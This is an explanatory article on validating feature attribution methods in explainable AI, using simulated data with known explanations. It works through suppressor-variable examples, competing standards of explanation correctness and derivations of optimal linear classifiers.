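# Testing feature attribution methods by joint analysis of data, model and method, and by simulation with known explanations

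## What is tested, and why the right answer must be known in advance

Feature attribution methods score how important each input is to a machine learning model. They are the main tools of explainable AI, which tries to make the outputs of such models understandable to people. Real data rarely contain the correct scores, so users have little to check a method's scores against. Researchers can instead construct a problem with a known answer. They specify how the data are generated, derive the best possible model for those data, and compare the method's scores for that model with the answer they fixed at the start.

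### Models and scores

Most of the models in question are supervised. A supervised model is a function that takes several inputs, called features, and estimates a quantity of interest, called the target. Developers fit the function to examples whose features and target are both known, then apply it to new cases. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a neural network that uses features such as age and existing conditions to predict whether a patient in critical care will die.

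An attribution method takes the fitted model and returns one number per feature. A global method gives age a single score for the whole model, while a local method gives age a separate score for each patient. The best-known methods arrive at these numbers in quite different ways:

- Gradient methods take the slope of the model's output with respect to each feature, that is, how fast the output changes as the feature changes.
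- SHAP approximates Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players, and so divides the model's output for one input among the features.
- LIME samples artificial inputs near the one in question, fits a simple linear model to the original model's outputs there, and reads the scores off the weights of that linear model.

### Why real data cannot settle the matter

In principle, a hospital can easily check a model's predictions by holding back some patients whose outcomes are on record and comparing the model's estimates with what happened. The same check is impossible for attribution scores because hospital records don't include how important a feature such as the patient's age was.

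Part of the right answer can be estimated from real data, but the estimate can contain errors. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, point out that statistical tests can look for an association between each single feature and the target. Because the sample is finite, such a test can miss a weak association. It can also miss information that lies only in a combination of features, which Wilming and colleagues expect in image recognition, where single pixels may look much the same in every class.

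Researchers have therefore relied on substitutes. One is the removal test, which deletes or scrambles the features with high scores and measures how much the model's performance drops. Another is human judgement. Ribeiro and colleagues, who introduced LIME in 2016, imagined a doctor whose software predicts that a patient has flu. LIME marks sneezing and headache as evidence for the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it, and the doctor uses this to decide whether to trust the prediction. But the doctor's verdict can test the scores only if the doctor already knows which features matter.

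An expert may reject a correct explanation because the top-ranked features are unfamiliar, when the model is using a real pattern that medicine has not yet discovered. Experts may also come to accept a wrong explanation. Haufe and colleagues warn that if a method keeps giving a high score to a feature unrelated to the disease, people may adapt their beliefs to the scores, which will then seem to confirm those beliefs. Wilming and colleagues describe a further case, in which a doctor recognises that a highlighted feature is unrelated to the disease and wrongly concludes that the model cannot be trusted, although it predicts as well as any model could.

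There is experimental evidence that people accept AI output too readily. In a 2023 *JAMA* study by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure from nine written cases. According to The Hospitalist, 226 of them received AI predictions with explanations and 231 received predictions alone. Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that accuracy rose by 4.4% when a standard model's predictions came with explanations, and fell by 11.3% when the model was systematically biased. The biased models' explanations highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80, but the clinicians' accuracy did not recover, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI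 across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a similar result from an earlier study of more than 1,500 people by Bansal and colleagues. Participants who saw an explanation with each recommendation were more likely to accept it, even when it was wrong.

Both studies examine how people respond to explanations of good and bad predictions, but neither varies how correct the explanations are. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did vary this in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, which was possible only because they had simulated both the data and the classifier. Their 200 participants saw curves with a highlighted region and had to predict the classifier's decision. Depending on the group, the highlighted region overlapped the true one by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. Participants predicted less accurately at 70% and 55% than at 100%, while the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive.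 In an exploratory analysis, participants' own ratings tracked their accuracy only in the group with fully correct explanations, so the ratings were uninformative when the explanation was partly wrong and a check would be needed. The task deliberately excluded domain knowledge, so experts in their own field might do better.

### The smallest example

Two features are enough to show how a score can mislead. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, imagined two sensors that record brain activity. The first sensor picks up the signal of interest together with a strong disturbance, such as the heartbeat. The second sensor picks up only the heartbeat. If z is the signal, which is also the target, the features are

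x1 = z + noise, x2 = the same noise.

For example, suppose z and the noise are independent, and each is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The four possible combinations then occur equally often.

| Target z | Noise | x1 | x2 | x1 − x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +2 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| −1 | +1 | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | −1 |

On its own, x2 is useless for predicting the target z. It equals +1 half of the time whether z is +1 or −1, so a guess based on x2 is right 50% of the time. A guess based on x1 is right 75% of the time, because x1 determines z when it equals +2 or −2, which happens half of the time, and gives no information about z when it equals 0. The difference x1 − x2 always equals z, whatever the size of the noise, because z + noise − noise = z.

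A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, so the model that computes this difference has the weights (1, −1). No other weights recover z exactly for noise of any size, because the weight on x1 must be 1 to return z at its full size, and the weight on x2 must then be −1 to cancel the noise. The gradient of a linear model consists of its weights, so a gradient method gives x1 and x2 scores of equal size. Anyone who takes a large score as a sign that a feature contains the signal will wrongly conclude that x2, which records only the heartbeat, contains brain activity. If the second sensor registers the heartbeat at half strength, the weight on x2 has to be −2, and x2 gets a score twice the size of x1's, although only x1 contains information about the target.

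In this example, x1 is an informative feature, meaning that it is statistically associated with the target z. The other feature, x2, is a suppressor variable: it is independent of z but still improves prediction, because it helps remove noise from an informative feature. Both z and x2 influence x1, which makes x1 a collider. Knowing the value of a collider creates a statistical link between its causes. Here, x2 alone gives no information about z, but once x1 is known to be 0, x2 = −1 implies z = +1 and x2 = +1 implies z = −1. A model that receives both features can use this conditional link to predict z.

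A confounder, by contrast, is a variable that influences both a feature and the target, creating an association between them. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, draw both cases as causal diagrams. If x2 is a confounder, arrows run from x2 to x1 and from x2 to the target. If x2 is a suppressor, arrows run to x1 from both x2 and the target, and none connects x2 with the target. Their example of confounding is a watermark in a set of images. A model that relies on the watermark can fail on new images that lack it. A suppressor has no association with the target that a model could wrongly rely on. Wilming and colleagues note that attribution methods do not distinguish the two cases in practice, so a user who sees a high score cannot tell which one is present.

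This matters outside brain imaging too. Wilming, Budding and colleagues describe a disease that is equally common in men and women, and a physiological marker whose normal level differs between the sexes. A good model subtracts the sex-specific level from the marker, so a clinician who finds sex among the important features may wrongly conclude that sex affects the risk of disease. An auditor who finds a high score for sex in a hiring model faces a similar problem. The model may use sex as a predictor of job performance, or it may use sex to remove an irrelevant difference from another feature, and the two cases call for different responses.

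### Three objects, analysed together

The model alone is not enough to determine whether the score for x2 is right. Suppose that, for a set of firms, x1 is income, x2 is costs, the two vary independently, and the target is profit. The best linear model again has the weights (1, −1), and a gradient method again returns scores of equal size. Here x2 is informative, because firms with higher costs tend to have lower profits. The model and the attribution method are the same as in the sensor example, and only the data differ.

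The test therefore needs three objects. The data-generating process is the full probabilistic or causal description of how the features and the target arise. The model is the function fitted to data from that process, and the attribution method is the algorithm that turns the model, and perhaps an input, into scores. Given all three, one can calculate the scores and compare them with a ground-truth explanation, which is the set or ranking of features that a correct explanation should return. Calling the score for x2 wrong in one case and right in the other assumes that a high score should indicate a statistical association with the target. Someone who only wants to know which inputs affect the model's output would accept the score in both cases.

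### From brain imaging to a general test

In a 2013 paper, published in *NeuroImage* in 2014, Haufe and colleagues warned that a surgeon who used a classifier's weights to decide where to cut might remove the wrong tissue and miss the right tissue. They distinguished the filter, the set of weights that extracts a signal from the sensors, from the pattern, which describes how strongly the signal appears in each sensor. In the two-sensor example, the filter is (1, −1) and the pattern is (1, 0). Haufe and colleagues derived a formula that converts a linear filter into its pattern, then compared filters and patterns on simulated 64-channel recordings in which the signal made up 10% of the data. They had chosen the true pattern for these simulations themselves.

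Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning how to explain neural networks*, brought the example to deep learning. They showed that DeConvNet and Guided BackProp, two methods that project a network's activity back onto the input image, return the filter (1, −1) when the network is linear, just as the gradient does. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through the network in shares, mixes the noise into its scores. They argued that a linear model is the simplest neural network, and that a method should work there before anyone trusts it on millions of parameters. Failure on a linear model does not prove failure on a deep one. However, they also examined the neurons of VGG16, a large image network, and found that directions learned from the data captured more of the information in each neuron's input than the weights did. This suggests that the weights in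 deep networks also serve largely to cancel noise.

In work dating back to 2021, Wilming, Budding and colleagues turned the 64-channel simulation into a benchmark for more than a dozen methods, most of which could not separate informative features from suppressors. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues later derived formulas for the scores that many popular methods give to two features with correlated Gaussian noise. Most of these methods gave the suppressor a non-zero score.

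In April 2026, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues still described joint theoretical analysis and simulation with known explanations as "not currently part of the standard toolkit". Haufe has a stake in the matter, as an author of four of the five papers in this line of work, including the 2026 one. Baer and colleagues in Eindhoven count scoring against known feature locations, usually in synthetic data, among the widely used forms of evaluation. Combining such scoring with theoretical analysis is probably still uncommon.

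Haufe and his co-authors trace the problem to developers designing an algorithm first and then demonstrating it on datasets of their own choosing, so that the algorithm itself defines the importance it is meant to measure. They propose six steps instead: (1) find out what users and other stakeholders need to know; (2) translate those needs into formal requirements and a defined problem; (3) design a method that solves the problem; (4) analyse the method theoretically against the requirements; (5) validate it empirically on benchmarks with a known ground truth; and (6) improve further qualities such as robustness. They concede that nobody can formally prove that the requirements match what the stakeholders meant, and recommend that people from several disciplines and professions agree on the requirements.

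The test takes its standard from step 2 and carries out steps 4 and 5. Its stages are as follows:

1. Decide what a correct explanation should return, and fix the ground-truth explanation.
2. Write down the data-generating process, including the noise and its correlations.
3. Derive the Bayes-optimal model, which has the lowest possible expected error for that process.
4. Derive the scores that the attribution method returns for this model.
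5. Compare the scores with the ground-truth explanation, and record any importance given to features that it marks as unimportant.
6. Where the algebra becomes intractable, generate synthetic data, train a network on them, check that the network relies on the intended features, and score the method's output against the same kind of known answer.

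## Deciding what makes an explanation correct

A tester has to choose a standard of correctness before running any attribution method, because one model can have several defensible explanations. There are three main candidates:

- Association with the target. A feature is important only if it is informative about the target Y. This standard leads to a data-based ground truth.
- Effect on the model's output. A feature is important if the output changes when that input changes and all the others stay the same. This standard leads to a model-based ground truth.
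- Causal effect on the target. A feature is important if changing it in the world would change Y. Researchers write do(X = x) for setting X to x from outside, as in an experiment, rather than observing that X happens to equal x. A feature meets this standard if the distribution of Y under do(X = x) depends on x.

### One model, three answers

The standards conflict even for a model that adds two numbers. *Explainable AI needs formal notions of explanation correctness* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of their 2026 paper, gives an example in which X1 = Y − X2 and X2 is independent of the target Y. The best model is X1 + X2, which always equals Y.

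For example, let Y be a person's monthly salary, X1 their savings and X2 their spending, and suppose (unrealistically) that spending is unrelated to salary. The model recovers the salary by adding savings and spending. Someone who earns 3,000 and spends 2,000 saves 1,000, and the model returns 1,000 + 2,000 = 3,000.

The gradient for spending is 1, the model's weight on that input, while the association between spending and salary is 0. Whether the gradient is a good explanation depends on the standard used to judge it and on what changing a feature means. If a clerk mistypes the spending as 2,500 and leaves the savings at 1,000, the output rises by 500 to 3,500, as the gradient predicts. If the person actually spends 500 more, their savings fall to 500 and the output stays at 500 + 2,500 = 3,000, which the gradient does not predict.

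Since the output always equals the salary, it is also independent of spending across people, so knowing what someone spends doesn't help predict the model's output for them. Haufe and colleagues conclude that such examples cast doubt on the idea of a model "using" a feature.

Savings are informative because people with higher salaries save more on average. But neither saving more nor spending more would raise anyone's salary, so both features are unimportant under the causal standard.

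| Standard | Savings (X1) | Spending (X2) |
|---|---|---|
| Association with the salary | Important | Unimportant |
| Effect on the model's output | Important | Important |
| Causal effect on the salary | Unimportant | Unimportant |

### Matching the standard to the purpose

One common purpose of explanations is to find confounded data, such as images with a watermark. As Haufe and colleagues point out, this requires a method that separates informative features from suppressors. Such a method is not enough, because a real symptom is also associated with the disease, and only knowledge of how the data arose can distinguish it from a watermark. The developer also needs to know whether the watermark affects the model's output, because a model that ignores it will do no worse on images without it.

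Pruning inputs requires a different criterion. A hospital that wants to stop measuring a biomarker needs to know whether predictions would get worse without it. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes unconditional association, where a feature helps to predict the target on its own, from conditional association, where it still helps when other features are already known. Pruning depends on conditional association given all the remaining features. By this criterion the suppressor has to stay, since nobody can recover the salary from savings alone. An informative feature, however, may be redundant. In one of the paper's examples, Y equals X1 and X2 is X1 with a little noise added, so X2 predicts Y well but adds nothing once X1 is known.

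A feature's effect on the output can also be a poor guide to whether to prune it. Ewald and colleagues construct a model that computes X1 − X2 from two identical features, both independent of the target. The output is always 0, so removing both features would not change the model's predictions. Yet the gradients are 1 and −1, and randomly shuffling X1 raises the expected squared error from 1 to 3, because the two features no longer cancel.

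For scientific discovery, researchers usually want features that are related to the target in the world, whether or not a particular model relies on them. Association is enough to generate a hypothesis, but a claim about mechanism must meet the causal standard.

When an explanation is used to choose an intervention, the right standard can be the effect on the real outcome or the effect on the model's output. A doctor who wants to lower a patient's risk of death needs features that causally affect survival, not just the predicted risk. A rejected loan applicant wants to change the model's output, but can only make changes that are possible in life, and these may alter several inputs at once. Higher spending, for example, reduces savings. The relevant effect is therefore that of the real-life change, including any changes it causes in other inputs. It equals the effect of editing one input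 only if the other inputs don't respond.

### The statistical association property

Haufe's group starts from association. Wilming and colleagues proposed in 2021 that the features an attribution method marks as important should always be a subset of the informative ones. The group now calls this requirement the statistical association property (SAP). Formally, for a feature X_j and target Y:

X_j is important ⇒ p(x_j, y) ≠ p(x_j) · p(y) for at least one pair of values x_j and y.

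The right-hand side is the definition of statistical dependence. If the joint probability equals the product for every pair of values, X_j and Y are independent, and the method has to give X_j a score of zero. On finite data, the score should not differ significantly from zero.

The argument that this is necessary rests on how people read the scores. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, imagine a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. The glucose reading is

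G = 85 + 0.4 · C + 40 · Y + noise,

where C is the carbohydrate in the breakfast in grams, and Y is 1 if the patient has diabetes and 0 if not. Breakfast and diabetes are independent. Consider a reading of 129. After a breakfast with 110 g of carbohydrate, this is the expected reading for a healthy patient, because 85 + 44 = 129. After a breakfast with 10 g, it is the expected reading for a patient with diabetes, because 85 + 4 + 40 = 129. A good model therefore lowers its estimate of the risk when the breakfast was large. Martin and Haufe found that Shapley values computed from these data link high carbohydrate intake to a lower probability of diabetes. Someone looking for risk factors might conclude that a large breakfast protects against the disease. A method with the SAP would give breakfast a score of zero and avoid this mistake.

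The SAP is not sufficient, because the implication runs in only one direction. A method that gives every feature a score of zero satisfies it. So does a method that reports each feature's correlation with the target without using the model, although it may give a high score to a feature that the model doesn't use. The SAP also permits a high score for a confounder, and it doesn't determine how large any score should be. Wilming and colleagues only divided features into important and unimportant ones because they considered the correct scores too difficult to define. Penalising a method for missing an informative feature requires a stronger standard than the SAP.

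Haufe and colleagues credit another group, Borgonovo and co-authors, with proposing a similar minimal requirement in 2023.

### True to the model or true to the data

The dispute between data-based and model-based standards is older than the SAP, and much of it concerns Shapley values. Calculating a feature's contribution requires comparing the model's output with and without that feature. Since most models cannot run with an input missing, the method averages the output over possible values of the missing inputs. For observational Shapley values, these come from cases whose known features resemble those of the case being explained. For interventional Shapley values, they come from all cases, which breaks any link between the known and the missing features.

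*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) argues for the interventional version. Its simplest example is a model that returns X1 and ignores X2, on data in which the two features are always equal and are 0 or 1 with equal probability. When both are 1, the output is 1, which is 1/2 above its average. Observational values give each feature 1/4, because knowing X2 is enough to know X1. Interventional values give 1/2 to X1 and 0 to X2. If an explanation is supposed to describe the model, the observational answer is wrong, because changing X2 cannot affect the output.

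They defend this by distinguishing an object's true features from the numbers entered for them into the algorithm. The entered numbers cause the output, however the true features affect one another, so the calculation requires no causal knowledge of the world. In the salary example, this means studying the clerk's typing error rather than a real change in spending.

Janzing and colleagues also report simulations with linear models, but these cannot settle the dispute. The researchers took a feature's correct attribution to be its weight multiplied by the difference between its value and its average. For a linear model, that is exactly the interventional Shapley value, so they assumed the standard that the simulations were meant to support.

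In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) reply that the right version depends on the application. In their first experiment, they trained a model to predict default on peer-to-peer loans. They then ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and replaced up to ten of them, one after another, with the average value. The predicted odds of default fell much further with the interventional ranking. This shows that interventional values identify the inputs that affect the model's output. It is weaker evidence that they help real applicants, who may be unable to change one feature while the rest stay fixed.

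The second experiment used measurements of 1,000 genes from patients with leukaemia. Chen and colleagues simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise, and fitted a lasso, a linear model that gives many features a weight of zero. The observational ranking recovered more of the 40 genes than the interventional ranking. The lasso tends to give weight to only one gene in a correlated group, and observational values pass some of that gene's credit to the others. The elastic net, another linear model, spreads its weights more evenly within such groups, and interventional values recovered more of the true genes from it than from the lasso. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while calculating the observational values took six hours. The choice of model can therefore affect an explanation as much as the choice of method.

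In the second experiment, the ground truth is the set of genes with a causal effect on the response. All the arrows run from genes to the response, so no gene plays the role of spending in the salary example, where the target and the suppressor both influence a feature. Success in the gene experiment therefore doesn't show that observational values handle suppressors correctly, and the breakfast example shows that they can fail.

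In the salary model, suppose the average salary is 2,500, the average spending 1,500 and the average savings 1,000. For the person who earns 3,000, spends 2,000 and saves 1,000, the output is 500 above average. Interventional Shapley values attribute all 500 to spending and nothing to savings, because that person's savings are average. If salary and spending are normally distributed, observational values attribute 250 to each. Neither version satisfies the SAP, so choosing the one that is "true to the data" is not the same as requiring association with the target.

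Defenders of the model standard can accept the score for spending, because the output depends on that entry and anyone protecting the model against faulty or forged records needs to know this. Haufe and colleagues object that spending and savings cannot change independently in reality, and that edited inputs no longer follow the data-generating process. They therefore doubt that the model's response to such inputs helps anyone understand the model. The objection is convincing when the explanation is supposed to describe people or diseases, but much less so when the concern is a broken sensor or a dishonest applicant, because either can change one input without changing the others.

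Janzing and colleagues and Chen and colleagues wrote before the SAP existed, and direct replies to it from outside Haufe's group appear to be rare. But Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) explicitly make the opposite choice in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*. They distinguish a ground truth based on the data-generating process from one based on the model's behaviour, and adopt the latter. For them, a correct explanation reports what influences the prediction, even if the model relies on a spurious correlation. They measure a component's true importance by removing it from the input and recording how far the output falls. In the salary model, setting the spending entry to zero lowers the output from 3,000 to 1,000, so spending would have an importance of 2,000.

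Miró-Nicolau and colleagues also warn that a ground truth defined without reference to the model may not match what the model does. This is a practical problem whenever a trained network differs from the optimal one. Their definition avoids it, but cannot be used to detect that a feature with a large effect has no association with the target.

### Features that matter only in combination

The most serious difficulty for the SAP comes from features that are uninformative alone but informative together. Let X1 and X2 be independent bits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let Y = X1 XOR X2, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. Whatever the value of X1, X2 is equally likely to match it or differ from it, so Y is 1 half of the time. X1 alone therefore gives no information about Y, and neither does X2 alone, but together they determine Y.

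The SAP requires a score of zero for both bits, which would leave a perfect prediction unexplained. Ewald and colleagues show that permutation importance, which shuffles one feature's values and measures the increase in error, is non-zero here, because a perfect model is right only half of the time after X1 is shuffled. By the SAP, this counts as a false-positive attribution. *Explaining the data or explaining a model?* (2020) compares several measures on the same XOR problem. Measures of dependence between the target and one feature at a time miss both bits, while Shapley values that divide up the dependence between the features and the target give the two bits equal credit. The built-in importance score of XGBoost, a popular library for models made of decision trees, also fails, because it gives all the credit to one bit although both are equally important.

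This matters especially for scientific discovery. Haufe and colleagues themselves give the example of a disease that depends on a complex interaction of unknown genetic factors, which researchers hope to find with attribution methods. If the interaction were an XOR, a method with the SAP would miss it.

Exact independence is easily broken in this example. If X1 is 1 with probability 0.6 instead of 0.5, then Y is 1 in 60% of cases when X2 is 0 and in 40% when X2 is 1. X2 is now informative, so the SAP no longer forbids a positive score for it, but X1 must still get zero. It seems odd that a slight bias in one bit should decide whether the other may count as important. Because exact independence is so easily broken, many interactions in practice will make single features somewhat informative on their own, though the association may be too weak to detect in a small sample.

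Accepting conditional association as well would mean that both bits could receive credit, because each is associated with Y once the other is known. It would also let back in every suppressor like spending, which is associated with salary once savings are known. Ewald and colleagues state that no single importance score can give insight into more than one type of association. *xplainfi* (2026), which presents a software package for calculating importance scores, also treats the distinction between marginal (unconditional) and conditional association as central, and cautions that scores based on a model's prediction error are not general measures of statistical dependence.

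Martin and Haufe concede the point about interactions and write that single-feature importance is insufficient. Their example, the product of two fair bits with values 0 and 1, doesn't quite work because X1 is informative on its own. The product is always 0 when X1 is 0, but equally likely to be 0 or 1 when X1 is 1. The argument holds if the values are −1 and +1, because the product is then a form of XOR.

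Martin and Haufe solve this by using the causal graph. Two variables are d-separated if every path between them is blocked, and a collider blocks a path as long as neither it nor any of its effects is known. In the salary example, the only path from spending to salary runs through savings, which is a collider, so spending and salary are d-separated. In the XOR example, an arrow runs from each bit to Y, so neither bit is d-separated from Y, even though each is independent of it on its own. They prove that their modified Shapley value, cc-Shapley, gives zero to every feature d-separated from the target, which includes spending. It also credits both XOR bits.

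This changes the requirement. D-separation always implies independence, but independence implies d-separation only if the graph is faithful, which rules out exact cancellations like the one in XOR. The new requirement is equivalent to the SAP in a faithful graph, but in the XOR example it permits scores that the SAP, read literally, forbids.

This approach requires someone to know the graph, which cannot always be worked out from data alone. Suppose that Y and X2 are independent fair bits, and X1 records whether they differ. The same four combinations of X1, X2 and Y occur with the same frequencies as before, and the best model is still X1 XOR X2. But the arrows now run from Y and X2 to X1, so X2 is a suppressor and should get a score of zero. No calculation based only on the data and the model can distinguish these two situations. With real data, researchers often have to rely on expert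 knowledge or strong assumptions to choose between them. In a simulation, the tester draws the arrows and can decide in advance whether X2 should get a nonzero score.

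## Specifying the data and deriving the optimal model

After choosing a standard of correctness, the tester needs a data-generating process simple enough to solve on paper. The usual starting point is

x = a · z + η,

where x is the list of features, z is the signal (here also the target), and η is noise that is independent of z and averages zero. The signal pattern a states how strongly the signal appears in each feature. A feature with a zero in a contains only noise and is independent of the target, so the tester can read the data-based ground truth directly off the pattern.

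The tester also chooses the noise covariance, which is the variance of the noise in each feature and how much the noise in different features varies together. Correlated noise can turn a feature whose entry in a is zero into a suppressor. The causal graph specifies the source of the correlation, such as a heartbeat that reaches two sensors.

The same form extends to larger problems. Wilming, Budding and colleagues add a distractor, a second source with its own pattern, to build their 64-pixel images. In *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) write x = A · s + ε, where s lists several hidden sources, each column of A is the pattern of one source, and ε is noise.

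Testers often make the noise normally distributed, with the same covariance for every value of the target. A linear model is then optimal for two classes. If the covariance differed between the classes, the best boundary would generally be curved, and a feature with the same average in both classes could still be informative through its spread.

### The Gaussian example

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues use a noisier version of the two-sensor example. The target z is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the signal pattern is a = (1, 0), so

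x1 = z + η1, x2 = η2.

The noise terms η1 and η2 are normally distributed with variances s1² and s2² and correlation c. Their covariance matrix Σ has the rows (s1², c·s1·s2) and (c·s1·s2, s2²). One setting in the paper is s1² = 0.8, s2² = 0.5 and c = 0.8.

To generate such data, take two independent standard normal variables, g1 and g2, and compute

x1 = z + 0.716 · g2 + 0.537 · g1, x2 = 0.707 · g2.

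Here g2 is a disturbance that reaches both sensors, like the heartbeat, and g1 is a disturbance that reaches only the first.

The tester should verify that x2 is independent of z before going further. In the formula, x2 contains only g2, so it has the same normal distribution in both classes. In the graph, the only path between x2 and z is x2 ← g2 → x1 ← z, and the collider x1 blocks it. In simulated data, the tester can compare the whole distribution of x2 in the two classes, because equal averages don't guarantee independence.

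This last check is useful because later processing can destroy the independence. Suppose the tester divides both features in each case by the larger of their absolute values, so that they fit between −1 and 1. When z = +1, noise of (0.5, 0.5) gives the features (1.5, 0.5), and rescaling changes x2 to 0.33. The equally likely noise of (−0.5, −0.5) gives (0.5, −0.5), and x2 becomes −1. When z = −1, the same two noise values give a rescaled x2 of 1 and −0.33. The rescaled x2 therefore contains information about the target, and a method that gives it a non-zero score no longer violates the SAP.

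The same data could also come from a different graph, in which x2 acts directly on x1 and x1 = z + 1.012 · x2 + 0.537 · g1. The optimal model would be the same and x2 would still be independent of z, but a real change in x2 would have a different effect. If x2 acts on x1, the optimal model cancels the change, as in the salary example, but if the two features only share a source, changing x2 leaves x1 as it was and the output changes.

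### Deriving the weights

The best classifier chooses the class that makes the observed features more probable. The average of x is a when z = +1 and −a when z = −1. Because both classes have the same normal noise, the logarithm of the ratio of their probability densities is

−½ (x − a)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − a) + ½ (x + a)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x + a) = 2 aᵀ Σ⁻¹ x.

The terms quadratic in x cancel, so the model is linear. The two classes are equally common, so the classifier should predict +1 when this expression is positive. The optimal weights w therefore point in the direction Σ⁻¹a.

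The inverse covariance matrix Σ⁻¹ is 1/(s1²·s2²·(1 − c²)) times the matrix with the rows (s2², −c·s1·s2) and (−c·s1·s2, s1²). Multiplying by a = (1, 0) picks out the first column, so

w2 / w1 = −c·s1·s2 / s2² = −c · s1/s2.

With the numbers above, the ratio is −0.8 · 0.894/0.707 = −1.012. Only the direction of the weights affects the decision, so Wilming and colleagues scale them to length 1. This gives about (0.703, −0.711), where the uninformative feature's weight is the larger in absolute value.

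The formula has a simple interpretation. The best estimate of η1 from x2 is (c·s1/s2) · x2, and the model subtracts this estimate from x1:

x1 − 1.012 · x2 = z + 0.537 · g1.

The shared disturbance g2 disappears completely. The model cannot remove g1, because x2 contains no trace of it.

As in the first two-sensor example, the weight on x2 grows when the second sensor registers the disturbance more weakly. Lowering s2² from 0.5 to 0.05 changes the ratio to −3.2, although x2 is as useful as before. Haufe and colleagues point out that such weights can be arbitrarily high. Recording x2 in different units would have the same effect.

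The derivation also works when the classes are not equally common. In the breakfast example of Martin and Haufe, 15% of patients have diabetes, carbohydrate intake C averages 60 g with a standard deviation of 25 g, and the remaining noise in the glucose reading G has a standard deviation of 10. The log-odds of diabetes are then

0.4 · (G − 105 − 0.4 · C) − 1.73,

where 105 is halfway between the baselines of 85 and 125, and −1.73 is the log-odds of a 15% risk. For a reading of 129, the probability of diabetes is 99.8% after a breakfast with 10 g of carbohydrate and less than 0.01% after one with 110 g.

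### How much the suppressor helps

Let Φ(t) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. A classifier that uses only x1 predicts the label from the sign of x1. It is wrong when the noise, which has a standard deviation of 0.894, opposes the signal and is larger than the signal's size of 1. Its accuracy is Φ(1/0.894) = Φ(1.118), or 86.8%.

After the subtraction, the noise variance is s1²·(1 − c²) = 0.8 · 0.36 = 0.288, and the standard deviation is 0.537. Accuracy rises to Φ(1/0.537) = Φ(1.863), or 96.9%, so adding a feature that is useless on its own removes about three quarters of the errors.

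| Noise correlation c | Optimal weights | x1 alone | x2 alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | 86.8% | 50% | 86.8% |
| 0.4 | (0.892, −0.451) | 86.8% | 50% | 88.9% |
| 0.8 | (0.703, −0.711) | 86.8% | 50% | 96.9% |

With c = 0, x2 contains no information about the noise in x1, and the optimal model gives x2 zero weight. This case is a useful control, because a method that gives x2 a nonzero score here cannot be responding to suppression. At c = 0.4, the weight on x2 is half as large as the weight on x1, although x2 adds only about two percentage points of accuracy.

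A short simulation can check the algebra by drawing z, g1 and g2 100,000 times, computing the features, and counting how often the signs of x1 and of x1 − 1.012 · x2 match z. In about 95% of runs, the two match rates should fall within roughly 0.2 and 0.1 percentage points, respectively, of the calculated accuracies. A logistic regression fitted to the same data should have weights near 6.94 and −7.03, the entries of 2Σ⁻¹a.

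Haufe and colleagues published a similar simulation in their brain-imaging paper. Their two classes have means (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), and the noise covariance has rows (1.02, −0.30) and (−0.30, 0.15). The optimal weights are proportional to (1, 2), so the suppressor's weight is positive and twice the informative feature's. In their simulated data, the correlation with the target was 0.83 for x1, 0.04 for x2 and 0.92 for the optimal combination. The formulas give 0.83, 0 and 0.92, so the 0.04 is sampling error.

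### Why the optimal model comes first

If a method gives x2 a high score in the Bayes-optimal model, its defenders cannot blame the model, because no other model predicts better on these data. In a trained network, they could attribute the same score to overfitting or to stopping training too early.

Training adds variation even in simple cases. Wilming and colleagues trained the same kind of linear classifier with two software packages, scikit-learn and Keras. In theory, both should have produced the same discriminant function, but their weights differed slightly. Analysing the optimal model first separates the effects of the data from those of the software.

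Choosing a linear model that ignores x2, as has been suggested, lowers accuracy in this example because the optimal linear weights are unique up to scale. The best linear classifier with zero weight on x2 reaches only 86.8%. A developer may still prefer it, since the optimal model depends on the correlation between the sensors. If their noise became uncorrelated after deployment, the model with weights (0.703, −0.711) would be right only 80.9% of the time.

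The optimal model is only a reference point, because a trained network may rely on x2 less than the optimal model does, or in a different way.

### When the suppressor carries a little signal

Real suppressors are unlikely to be perfectly independent of the target. Wilming and colleagues consider this in an appendix, where they change the signal pattern to (1, ε), so that x2 = ε · z + η2. They report the same weights as before, plus a constant offset. However, they derive this from the class averages (1, ε) and (−1, ε), which would mean that x2 is higher by ε in both classes and still contains no signal. The process they specify has the averages (1, ε) and (−1, −ε). The offset is then zero and the weights do change, because they now point in the direction Σ⁻¹(1, ε):

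w2 / w1 = (ε·s1² − c·s1·s2) / (s2² − ε·c·s1·s2).

For the same variances and c = 0.8, the results are:

| Signal in x2 (ε) | w2/w1 | x2 alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.012 | 50.0% | 96.9% |
| 0.1 | −0.948 | 55.6% | 95.4% |
| 0.3 | −0.764 | 66.4% | 91.4% |
| 0.632 | 0 | 81.4% | 86.8% |
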